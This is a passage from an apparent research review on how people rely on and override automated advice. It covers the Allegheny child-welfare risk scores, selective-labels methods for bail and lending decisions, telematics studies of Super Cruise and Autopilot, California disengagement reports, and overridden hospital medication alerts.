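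The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores, most of them only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, worked out what each score should have been. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those. That left 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017.

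They first checked that workers used the score at all, since a wrong score cannot mislead people who ignore it. The share of reports investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, probably because the county could not afford more investigations. But the share investigated among cases that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

The main test compares cases that looked the same on the screen. If workers had simply followed the score, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct.

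| What the screen showed | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Flag should not have appeared | 57% |

Workers were far more likely to investigate when the displayed score understated the risk, and the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score understated the risk, compared with 15% of the rest.

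Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted these scores, except at the top of the scale. Even when a flag was wrong, workers investigated at a rate only nine percentage points below the rate for all flagged cases. They may sometimes have recognised that a flag was wrong and investigated anyway to avoid asking a supervisor.

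### How much the Allegheny fault can show

The study's "correct" score is the score the model would have produced with the right inputs, and the model could still be wrong about a family. The results therefore show whether workers noticed one kind of error, but not how often they made the best decision for the child.

The errors in the displayed scores were also not random. In a 2022 re-analysis with a somewhat different sample, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from a case's features how far off its score would be. Among investigated cases with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low were more likely to end in services. These cases seem to have been more serious than even the correct score indicated. Workers may therefore have responded to what they heard on the phone without suspecting the score. Their decisions still rule out blind obedience to the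 score, but they are weaker evidence that people can detect a faulty tool.

Only 41 reports in the re-analysis had a flag that should not have appeared, so any percentage based on them has a margin of error of up to 15 points. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these reports as for similar ones that correctly had no flag. This result (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01, but it is weak evidence of over-reliance on the flag. It is compatible with the 57% in the table, since workers can resist wrong flags more than right ones and still follow some of the wrong ones.

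These workers were also in a good position to catch this error because they had heard the call, they could look up the correct records that the tool had misread, and many had done the job before the score was introduced. Staff who had seen only the score, or who had learned the job with it, might have done much worse.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The county knows what its social workers found in the families they visited, but not what they would have found in the others. If a call worker wrongly closed a case, the records may never show it. People's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan.

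*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that such records prove little by themselves. A judge who detains a seemingly low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, but may also have learned something in court that isn't in the file, or may care more about some kinds of defendant than others. If researchers allow for every such explanation, they can't call any pattern of decisions a mistake.

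Two further pieces of information make mistakes detectable. The first is a range for the missing outcomes, which researchers can calculate when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If all 100 had gone free, between 18 and 28 would have missed court. Apart from chance differences, the same range should apply to the strict judge's 100. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detained would have missed court (22.5% to 47.5%). Without the lenient judge's results, the range would be 0 to 100%.

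The other is an assumption that some facts about a defendant matter to the judge only as signs of risk. Suppose the strict judge released 11 people who had often missed court before, and six of them (55%) missed it again. These people were riskier than the ones the judge detained, of whom at most 47.5% would have missed court. If past absences matter only as a sign of risk, the judge has made a mistake, whatever was said in court.

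Using tests of this kind, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges underestimated how much the safest and riskiest defendants differed. Rambachan calculates that letting an algorithm decide only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants would do at least as well as the judges, but letting it decide every case could do worse, depending on how one weighs missed hearings against detention. A company that wants to restrict overrides could use the same approach to find the cases in which its staff's discretion does harm, if it assigns cases to staff more or less at random.

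### Giving the user the benefit of the doubt

Without random assignment, an analyst can still check whether a conclusion would hold in the worst case. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this approach to test whether another algorithm could beat the one in use on both accuracy and fairness. They fill in every missing outcome as if the existing algorithm had been right. If an alternative still makes fewer errors for both groups of people and is no less fair, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes were.

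The same reasoning applies to overrides. Suppose a loan officer overrides an AI 100 times. In 80 cases the officer lends against its advice, and 60 of those borrowers default. In the other 20 the officer refuses applicants whom the AI would have accepted, and nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Even if all 20 would have defaulted, the officer was right in only 40 of the 100 cases. But if the officer had made 50 loans against the AI's advice, with 37 defaults, and 50 refusals, the officer could have been right anywhere between 13 and 63 times, and nobody could tell from the log whether the officer or the AI was right more often.

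To get a single figure instead of a range, the analyst has to assume that the missing outcomes resemble those of similar cases in the records. Liu and colleagues show that their method gives such a figure under this assumption. The assumption fails if the officer refused people for reasons that are not on file, such as a payslip that looked forged. It is more believable in the Utah trial, because judges there decided from documents without a live hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained the same documents. The analyst also needs some similar cases with known outcomes, and there are none if experts always close that kind of case.

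Randomly withholding advice gets round part of the problem. In the bail trials, nobody sees whether a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved well if simply released. But the lot makes the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share would have misbehaved on release in each. Let b be the share of defendants who get cash bail, m the share whom the judge releases and who then misbehave, and q the share who would misbehave if all were released. The judge's errors are the m defendants released wrongly plus the b − (q − m) given bail unnecessarily, so

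error rate = 2m + b − q

Nobody knows q, but it is the same with and without the advice, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose judges without the advice set bail for 30% of defendants and release 10% who then misbehave, while judges with it set bail for 28% and release 10.5% who then misbehave. The error rates are 50% − q and 49% − q, so the advice prevents one error per 100 defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this subtraction to tell that the judge's error rate had not improved, although they could not calculate the rate itself.

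Sometimes an organization can collect the outcomes missing from its logs. A software company can run a random sample of rejected suggestions through its tests without releasing any of them. A hotline could visit a small random sample of the families whose cases it would otherwise close, though each visit takes a social worker's time and intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong. A court, however, cannot release a random sample of dangerous defendants to see what they do.

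## Driver assistance: switching on, taking over and disengagement reports

Much of the evidence about reliance on driver assistance comes from cars in ordinary use, because a carmaker cannot stage hazards on a public motorway to see whether its customers notice them. Many new cars send data to their manufacturer over a mobile connection, a technique called telematics. The data typically include when a feature switched on or off, the car's location, its speed and how hard it braked. They rarely include video, so they don't show whether the driver was watching the road.

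Some driver-assistance features only warn the driver. Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers and controls the speed for long stretches, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' (GM's) Super Cruise are examples. In a self-driving test vehicle, the software is meant to do all the driving, and a test driver may sit behind the wheel in case it fails. Autopilot owners can use the system as much or as little as they like, whereas test drivers take over as part of their job.

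An analyst has to consider separately whether drivers leave a feature on, how much of the driving it does, and who ends each stretch of automated driving and why. A driver can leave a lane warning on for a year and ignore it, or cover hundreds of miles with Super Cruise but interrupt it every few minutes.

### Whether drivers leave a feature on

For *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) collected data from 1,958 owners of GM cars over about a year. One feature warned of an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead, and the other warned when the driver crossed a lane marking without signalling. In the Chevrolets, both features beeped. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat 90% of the time.

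| Feature | Typical warnings per 100 miles | Time switched off, with beeps (Chevrolet) | Time switched off, with vibrating seat (Cadillac) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 37.4 | 71% | 38% |
| Forward collision warning | 1.1 | 17% | 6% |

Drivers got about 34 lane warnings for every collision warning, which probably explains much of the difference between the two rows. Reliability is unlikely to explain the difference between beeps and vibration, because Chevrolet and Cadillac both used GM's camera-based systems. Owners of the two makes may differ in other ways, but Cadillac drivers chose the vibrating seat over beeps, which suggests that beeps annoy people.

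A lane warning can also be correct but useless, for example when a driver changes lanes on purpose without signalling. A driver who turns the system off after 20 such warnings may still think it is accurate.

While a feature was off, the cars still logged the warnings they would have given, much as in shadow mode. The typical rate of lane warnings was 29% higher with the feature off than with it on. Perhaps drivers had learned from the warnings to signal, or perhaps the drivers who set off the most warnings were the ones who switched the feature off. Chevrolet drivers who spent more time over the right-hand lane marking tended to switch it off more, which supports the second explanation, so some of those who switched it off may have been the people who needed it most.

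The hidden warnings also help show how much drivers depended on the collision warning. When the car ahead was slowing, drivers braked within three seconds of 81% of warnings. When the system had mistaken oncoming traffic for a hazard, they did so after 34%. Drivers brake for a slowing car anyway, so this gap is weak evidence that they could tell right warnings from wrong ones. When the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers with the feature off braked only 0.07 seconds later than those using its earliest setting. A car going 70 mph travels about seven feet in that time. Drivers chose their own settings, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment, but it suggests that most of them were watching the road and did not wait for the warning.

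The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, sends observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars in for service. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) found lane systems switched on in 51% of 983 vehicles in 2016. Tactile warnings were on in 54% of vehicles and audible ones in 46%, according to IIHS, a smaller gap than in the GM study. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) reported that lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles when they repeated the count in 2023.

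Between 2016 and 2023, the share of vehicles that could steer or brake themselves back into the lane rose from 44% to 99%, and most manufacturers replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. In 2023, slightly over half of the vehicles had the off switch in a settings menu, and their lane systems were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Cox and colleagues also cite research in which drivers more often left on the systems that steered earlier and prevented more drifts. The rise in use from 51% to 87% therefore reflects better systems, less annoying warnings and off switches that take more effort to reach. The mix of brands also contributed, because Mazdas and Volvos, which had high rates, each made up about a third of the later sample. But usage also rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos considered separately.

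Even checking the settings directly can mislead. On 254 of the Mazdas, drivers could press a button that disabled the lane system until they next started the car. The observers recorded the permanent setting in the menu, so they would have counted someone who pressed the button on every drive as a user.

Defaults affect these figures too. Audible speeding warnings were on in only 14% of the vehicles that offered them, although Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 60% of drivers were open to keeping one on. At least one Mazda model came with speed warnings off, and only 2% of Mazdas in the study had the audible one on. GM's automatic braking for pedestrians, by contrast, comes switched on. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues found in *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* that 98.3% of vehicles kept the factory setting throughout, and took this as a sign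 of widespread acceptance. But the system braked automatically in only 1% of the vehicles, so nearly all the owners who kept the setting had never experienced the braking.

### How much of the driving the system does

Super Cruise lets people drive hands-free on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are facing the road. Between February 2020 and April 2021, LeBlanc and colleagues collected data from 2,642 Cadillacs with the system. Drivers switched it on at least once in 72% of the cars that had travelled at least 100 miles and used a motorway.

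Drivers used Super Cruise for 18% of all motorway miles, but for 45% of the miles on which the car met every condition for using it. Some of those conditions were outside the driver's control, such as whether the car could detect the lane lines. Another was that the driver had enabled adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The 45% therefore leaves out miles on which the driver wanted no automation at all, while the 18% includes miles on which Super Cruise was unavailable. The share of miles on which drivers use the system when it is available lies between the two.

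Both figures also leave out large differences between cars. Of the cars driven with Super Cruise on motorways, 46% used it for a tenth of their motorway distance or less, and 14% used it for more than half.

Drivers used Super Cruise selectively. The odds that they engaged it on a stretch of motorway were 2.6 times as high when traffic flowed freely throughout as when it never did, and 25% lower in heavy rain than in dry weather. LeBlanc and colleagues note that this is broadly in line with the owner's manual, which warns against using the system in complex or uncertain conditions.

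Drivers seem to rely on Super Cruise more where it can work more easily, which is encouraging. But they used ordinary adaptive cruise control in much the same pattern, and people may find any automation more comfortable on an open road. Rain can also hide lane markings and make Super Cruise unavailable, so lower use in rain may not be the driver's choice. To separate these explanations, GM would need to know how often the system makes mistakes in each condition, and then see whether drivers use it more in rain after a software update improves how it performs there.

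### Who ends each stretch, and why

Half of the Super Cruise engagements lasted less than 2.6 minutes. When drivers re-engaged the system on the same trip, half of the gaps were shorter than 49 seconds, so the short engagements may not indicate widespread rejection. In 57% of engagements the driver steered briefly without ending the engagement, for example to change lanes, which these cars could not do by themselves.

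When Super Cruise needs the driver to steer, it issues a takeover request. LeBlanc and colleagues sorted 137,548 of these by cause.

| What led to the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The system reached a limit, such as missing lane markings or the end of the mapped road | 58% |
| The driver had just received a reminder to pay attention | 24% |
| The driver was already steering, for example onto an exit ramp | 12% |
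| The driver ended Super Cruise, for example by braking, without taking the wheel | 4% |
| The car detected a fault | 2% |

The number of takeover requests per mile would be a poor measure of the system's reliability or of drivers' reliance on it. The rate would rise if GM's customers moved to a region with fewer mapped roads. The 24% of requests that followed a reminder are not all evidence of inattention, because the camera sometimes loses track of the driver's eyes.

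The telemetry is least informative about the most worrying cases. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, Super Cruise eventually stops the car in its lane. This happened six times, twice to cars that had been travelling at over 60 mph. Without video, LeBlanc and colleagues could not tell whether the driver was asleep, had steered without the car detecting it, or wanted to see what would happen. They also could not explain why hard braking was unusually common after takeover requests away from exits, because the data did not show whether the driver or the car had braked.

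LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected more data of the same kind for *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, following 5,829 newer cars for ten months. Again, drivers used Super Cruise at least once in 72% of the cars, and they received an attention reminder in about half of engagements. The researchers counted 19 stops in the lane among 248,883 takeover requests. Most of the stops began below 25 mph, perhaps in slow traffic, but the telemetry still did not show what the drivers had been doing.

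### What the surroundings add

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have put cameras in cars to record some of what telemetry misses. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) used data from that project to study 739 takeovers by 16 men, eight driving with Super Cruise and eight with Autopilot. They grouped the takeovers by what the car did in the next ten seconds, then used video and maps to examine the surroundings.

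After about two-thirds of the takeovers, the car was driven steadily at motorway speed. In about 40% of those with location data, the car left the motorway within a minute. Even hard braking was often routine. Of the Super Cruise takeovers followed by strong braking at speed, 42% came shortly before an exit, by about 15 seconds on average. An analyst with only the speed and brake data could easily have classified these as emergencies.

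Yang and colleagues also cite interviews in which Tesla drivers explained why they switch Autopilot off. Some did so because it braked harshly or stayed behind a slow vehicle, some because they thought it could not handle a curve or a merging lane, and some because they were short of time. Only some of these reasons involve judging whether the system is likely to make a mistake.

### Whether prompt takeovers show vigilance

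The most optimistic findings about Autopilot come from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an early paper by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people then reviewed the recordings and judged that the driver had anticipated the situation or responded in time in every case.

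This is better evidence than a count of disengagements, because someone looked at what was happening on the road. But the researchers started from disengagements, so they could not find hazards that drivers missed and that passed without a disengagement. Suppose two drivers each meet 100 hazards. The first notices all of them and takes over in time. The second takes over in time for 90 and misses ten, but Autopilot or another motorist happens to prevent a crash each time. Both drivers will have a perfect record of prompt takeovers, one based on 100 cases and the other on 90.

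The judges, too, were mostly assessing foresight. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers had acted before the problem arose in 90.6% of the tricky situations. These drivers were evidently paying attention, but nobody knows how many of the situations Autopilot would have handled safely, so the study cannot show how often taking over was necessary.

Finding no failures is less reassuring than it seems, even if the researchers missed none. Rei's summary gives 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, or about 112,500. When an event has not happened in n miles, a standard rule puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3/n, which here is one failure per 37,500 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 4,000 miles a year on Autopilot would miss a hazard about once in nine years, and a million such drivers would miss over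 100,000 a year. Most of those misses would probably end harmlessly, but the study was far too small to rule out a failure rate this high.

Crash records have the same weakness. In about 4.5 million miles with the system engaged, the two Super Cruise studies recorded no crashes serious enough for the car to report automatically. By the same rule, the true rate could be as high as one crash per 1.5 million miles. In the first study, similar cars without Super Cruise had no such crashes on these roads either, so the result does not show whether drivers supervised the system well.

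The drivers in the MIT data may also have been unusually careful. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who acknowledged a possible bias against Fridman, pointed out in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that MIT had screened the driving records of people who borrowed its cars and given them extra training. Other participants were Tesla owners, some recruited through fan forums, who might have wanted to make Autopilot look safe.

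Niedermeyer also discussed Fridman and colleagues' caveat that drivers may have stayed alert partly because Autopilot made enough mistakes to keep them on their guard. Drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 Autopilot miles, so they had plenty of reminders to watch the road. If a later version needs help only once in 5,000 miles, a driver may go a year without a reminder, and the vigilance recorded with the older version may not last.

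### Where drivers look

Other MIT studies measured attention directly. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined whether 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways lost focus gradually while Autopilot was on. Glances down or at the central screen rose by more than 18% immediately after the drivers engaged it, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. Boredom after a long stretch of automation therefore can't be the whole explanation for their inattention.

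*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers ended Autopilot in non-critical situations. InsideEVs reports that the drivers looked away from the road more and made fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on. These occasions may understate how much drivers usually look away while using Autopilot, since someone about to take over has a reason to look at the road.

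These results are compatible with those of Fridman and colleagues, because a driver can look away more often and still look back in time for every hazard in the sample. The disagreement is about how much looking away is acceptable. Comparing assisted with manual driving does not settle this, because a driver who does not have to steer may need to look at the lane markings less often.

The rule for when checking is worthwhile can be roughly applied to watching the road. Suppose a car needs the driver's help once in 1,000 miles, and one in ten failures to help leads to a crash costing $50,000. Not watching then costs an average of $5 per mile, or $300 an hour at 60 mph, far more than most people would pay to read their messages. If the car needed help only once in 100,000 miles, the cost would be $3 an hour, and some drivers might prefer to read. These estimates leave out fatal crashes, and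 other road users would bear part of the loss without having agreed to the risk. A driver also has no practical way to confirm from experience that a car needs help so rarely. The cars that Fridman and colleagues studied met a tricky situation about every 13 minutes at 60 mph, so constant supervision was clearly the right standard for them.

### How attention changes over weeks of use

The clearest example of a misleading log comes from Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*. They filmed 14 people, all new to partial automation, who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked for hands on the wheel by sensing small turning forces. If it sensed none, it showed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

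| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The video showed that drivers were spending more time on other activities and looking away from the road more, but a manufacturer that tracked only response times and escalations would conclude that they were becoming more attentive. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the car warned them, and then responded just in time.

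The reminders could also overstate inattention. In about half of the first-stage cases that the researchers could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers ended 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the steep fall may mostly reflect that person.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, found a similar trend in another make of car. They filmed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks, and measured how often the drivers handled a phone or other object, used the car's controls or took both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to do these things with the automation on than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this behaviour had become more common with the automation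 on since the first two weeks, and in the third it was common from the start.

It is hard to say why the third group differed. Volvo had updated the software twice, so the system worked on more stretches of road and gave more insistent warnings. The researchers had also changed the training to emphasise the benefits of the automation. The drivers may have been different too, as they held a phone for 9% of their filmed motorway driving, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other groups.

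Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 regular users of systems from GM, Nissan and Tesla. Users of all three brands said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on than while driving unassisted.

A larger field study, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found otherwise. Researchers working for the American road safety regulator lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each, and the drivers covered 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated. The drivers did engage in other tasks, but this was not related to whether the automation was on, and the researchers considered their behaviour consistent with active supervision. With 120 drivers, this result is hard to dismiss. The studies used different cars and measures,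 and attention may depend heavily on how each system monitors and warns the driver. Makers of the systems in which researchers found declining attention therefore have reason to worry, but the evidence is not strong enough to assume the same decline with every system.

### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving vehicles on California's roads have had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The number of miles a company drives per disengagement depends heavily on when it tells its test drivers to take over, so it is a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

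Suppose two companies use equally good software that requires a driver to take over 20 times in 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 200 times and catch all 20 problems. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 15 times, all for real problems, and are too late for the other five. The first company reports one disengagement per 500 miles and the second one per 6,667 miles. By this measure the second appears about 13 times better, though its testing is more dangerous.

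A company can also improve its disengagement figure by moving its tests from a busy city centre to a quiet suburb. If it takes the driver out of the car, nobody on board can take over, so disengagements by the driver disappear whether or not the software has improved.

Disengagement reports are even less suited to measuring reliance, because test drivers don't decide whether the automation is worth using. Their employer has told them to use it and pays them to watch it. If they rarely take over, we can infer little about how a customer would behave without instructions.

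The DMV was still publishing figures from these reports in 2026. It wants to replace them with system-failure reports, which would exclude many routine takeovers and bring the count closer to a measure of reliability. The count would still depend on how well companies recognise failures, and comparing companies would still require knowing how many miles each drove on each type of road. To find out whether a takeover was necessary, a company can replay the recorded scene in a simulator and let the software continue without the driver. For the cautious company in the example, that could separate the 20 takeovers that prevented a problem from the 180 that did not.

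## Clinical decision support: overridden alerts and ignored advice

Overrides are easier to judge in hospitals than in cars, where telemetry seldom shows whether a takeover was necessary, because a patient's chart contains laboratory results, other prescriptions and often what happened next. Researchers have used charts mainly to study medication alerts, which warn a doctor that a drug may interact with another, duplicate one the patient already takes, or be unsafe for someone with an allergy or weak kidneys. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor has the same choice of whether to follow the advice.

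### Overrides checked against patient charts

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed some alert rules to reduce false alarms. The alerts warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury. A doctor could cancel the prescription or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu. Over three years, doctors overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts, or 60%.

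The researchers then took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The percentage may be different for prescribers who overrode less often. Reviewers also classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate regardless of the patient's circumstances, so they may have counted some well-considered exceptions as mistakes.

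The charts also showed that the reasons doctors chose from the menu can be misleading. Doctors gave the most common reason, "will monitor as recommended", in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). An analyst with only the log would probably count all 121 as careful decisions. The analyst might also count as careless the 80 cases in which the doctor picked "other" and typed nothing, but Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them.

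*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018) is a similar study of hospital patients. Doctors overrode 73.3% of the common types of alert (allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs), and about 60% of all overrides were appropriate. But when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists the same study with an override rate of 46.2%, which is 27 points lower, probably because that figure also includes the less common types of alert.

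### Similar override rates, different quality

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, in which alert override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. An earlier outpatient study by Nanji's group offers a useful comparison because doctors overrode three types of alert almost equally often.

| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warranted alerts followed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
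| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 78% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 30% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 24% |

The last column follows from the other two. Call an alert warranted if overriding it would be inappropriate. Let O be the override rate and g the share of overrides that were appropriate. Doctors can have followed only the alerts they did not override, and at best all of those were warranted, so

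share of warranted alerts followed ≤ (1 − O) / (1 − O·g)

For kidney alerts this gives 0.22 / 0.906, or 24%. The true share is lower if doctors also followed some alerts they should have overridden, but the studies could not show this because reviewers looked only at overrides. The allergy alerts mostly needed better rules, while the kidney alerts needed more attention from doctors. A dashboard would miss this difference, because it would show either the same problem for all three types or no problem for any of them.

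A lower override rate can accompany worse decisions. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined over 16,000 interaction alerts from a newly installed commercial prescribing system. Doctors overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors followed at most about 7% of the alerts they should have followed. Doctors overrode fewer of the alerts for the highest-priority interactions (87%), but reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. That result may largely reflect how high-priority interactions are defined, since a drug pair is usually listed as high-priority because doctors should almost never prescribe it.

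The share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on the reviewers' criteria. In two of the intensive-care studies that Poly and colleagues list, doctors overrode 87% and 92% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study and 82% in the other. Intensive-care doctors are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably comes mostly from the alerts or the reviewers' criteria, even though reviewers within a study usually agreed closely.

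Evidence suggests that these judgements identify dangerous decisions. In an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues, which was included in the review, 16.5 adverse drug events followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. Suppose two hospitals each override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and 10% of the overrides are inappropriate in one and 60% in the other. At the intensive-care rates, the first would have about 37 adverse events and the second about 99. Some of that difference might remain even if doctors followed every warranted alert, because patients whose alerts are inappropriately overridden may be sicker or need riskier drugs. Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse events per 100 overrides, but without a figure for similar prescriptions that doctors changed, we can't tell how many the overrides caused.

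### What counts as an override

If a doctor deletes a prescription after an alert and enters the same one an hour later, the log may show that the doctor followed the alert and then wrote a new prescription. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) counted such cases as overrides if the doctor re-ordered the drug for the same patient within 48 hours.

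The study took place in an emergency department in Seoul, where alerts appear beside the prescription and require no response. From 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, the researchers drew 200 cases that the log counted as overridden and 182 that it counted as followed. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then read the charts and found that only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. The table shows how the results changed under the new definition.

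| | Overridden according to the log | Overridden according to the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 14 (50%) | 15 (54%) |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 186 (53%) | 340 (96%) |

Judging from the log, the doctors could not tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. The charts suggest that they could. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that the log counted as followed ended with the doctor prescribing the drug anyway, and nearly all of those alerts were irrelevant. Discrimination rises from about 3 points to about 42. (The sample was roughly half overrides by design, so the percentages do not describe the whole department.)

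With only 28 relevant alerts, the 54% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about whether the doctor had responded well. The 48-hour rule can also misclassify a doctor who responds to the alert as intended, by cancelling the drug, checking the patient's kidney function and then prescribing it again.

An earlier study of the same department, using only the log, put the override rate at 61.9%, while Park and colleagues found 92.9%. They attribute part of the increase to the new definition, but they also selected alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed the database behind its alerts. The increase therefore doesn't show that doctors had become less willing to follow advice.

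### Alert fatigue and other explanations

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, the clinical version of habituation. If fatigue causes overrides, doctors who see more alerts should override a larger share of them.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* seems to confirm this for kidney-related alerts. The 40 prescribers who saw more than 20 such alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 had an average override rate of 70%. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

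But overriding alerts can also cause more of them. Two doctors might each have ten patients on an unsuitable drug that needs renewing four times a year. One changes each prescription at its first alert and sees ten alerts that year. The other overrides every time and sees 40. The doctor with more alerts has the higher override rate, although neither has changed how they respond to alerts.

Bryant and colleagues found no link at two university hospitals between how many alerts a physician received and how often the physician overrode them. This is limited evidence against alert fatigue. The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the physicians overrode about 93% of the 2,455 alerts, so those who received the most had little room to override a larger share. The data also covered only four days in June 2013, according to Poly and colleagues,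 and so short a comparison would not reveal fatigue if all the physicians had been tired of alerts for years.

However, doctors do not seem to dismiss every alert by reflex. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports on 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Senior doctors overrode 56% of alerts, compared with 64% for those still in training. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Although sicker patients may get different drugs and therefore different alerts, this difference is what one would expect if doctors paid more attention when an error would do more harm.

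The alert itself is often badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. One reminds staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and staff took no action on it 99% of the time. It appeared to physicians who opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. The list was indeed unverified, but the physician could not yet verify it. Other alerts existed because regulations required a reminder, and one about isolating infectious patients became much more frequent around the time the hospital ended universal masking.

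The number of alerts in a log may also understate how often devices interrupt people. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, recommend measuring software alerts separately from the alarms of bedside monitors, which have different causes and require different responses. A nurse could ignore a software alert because monitors have been sounding all morning, and the alert log would not record those alarms.

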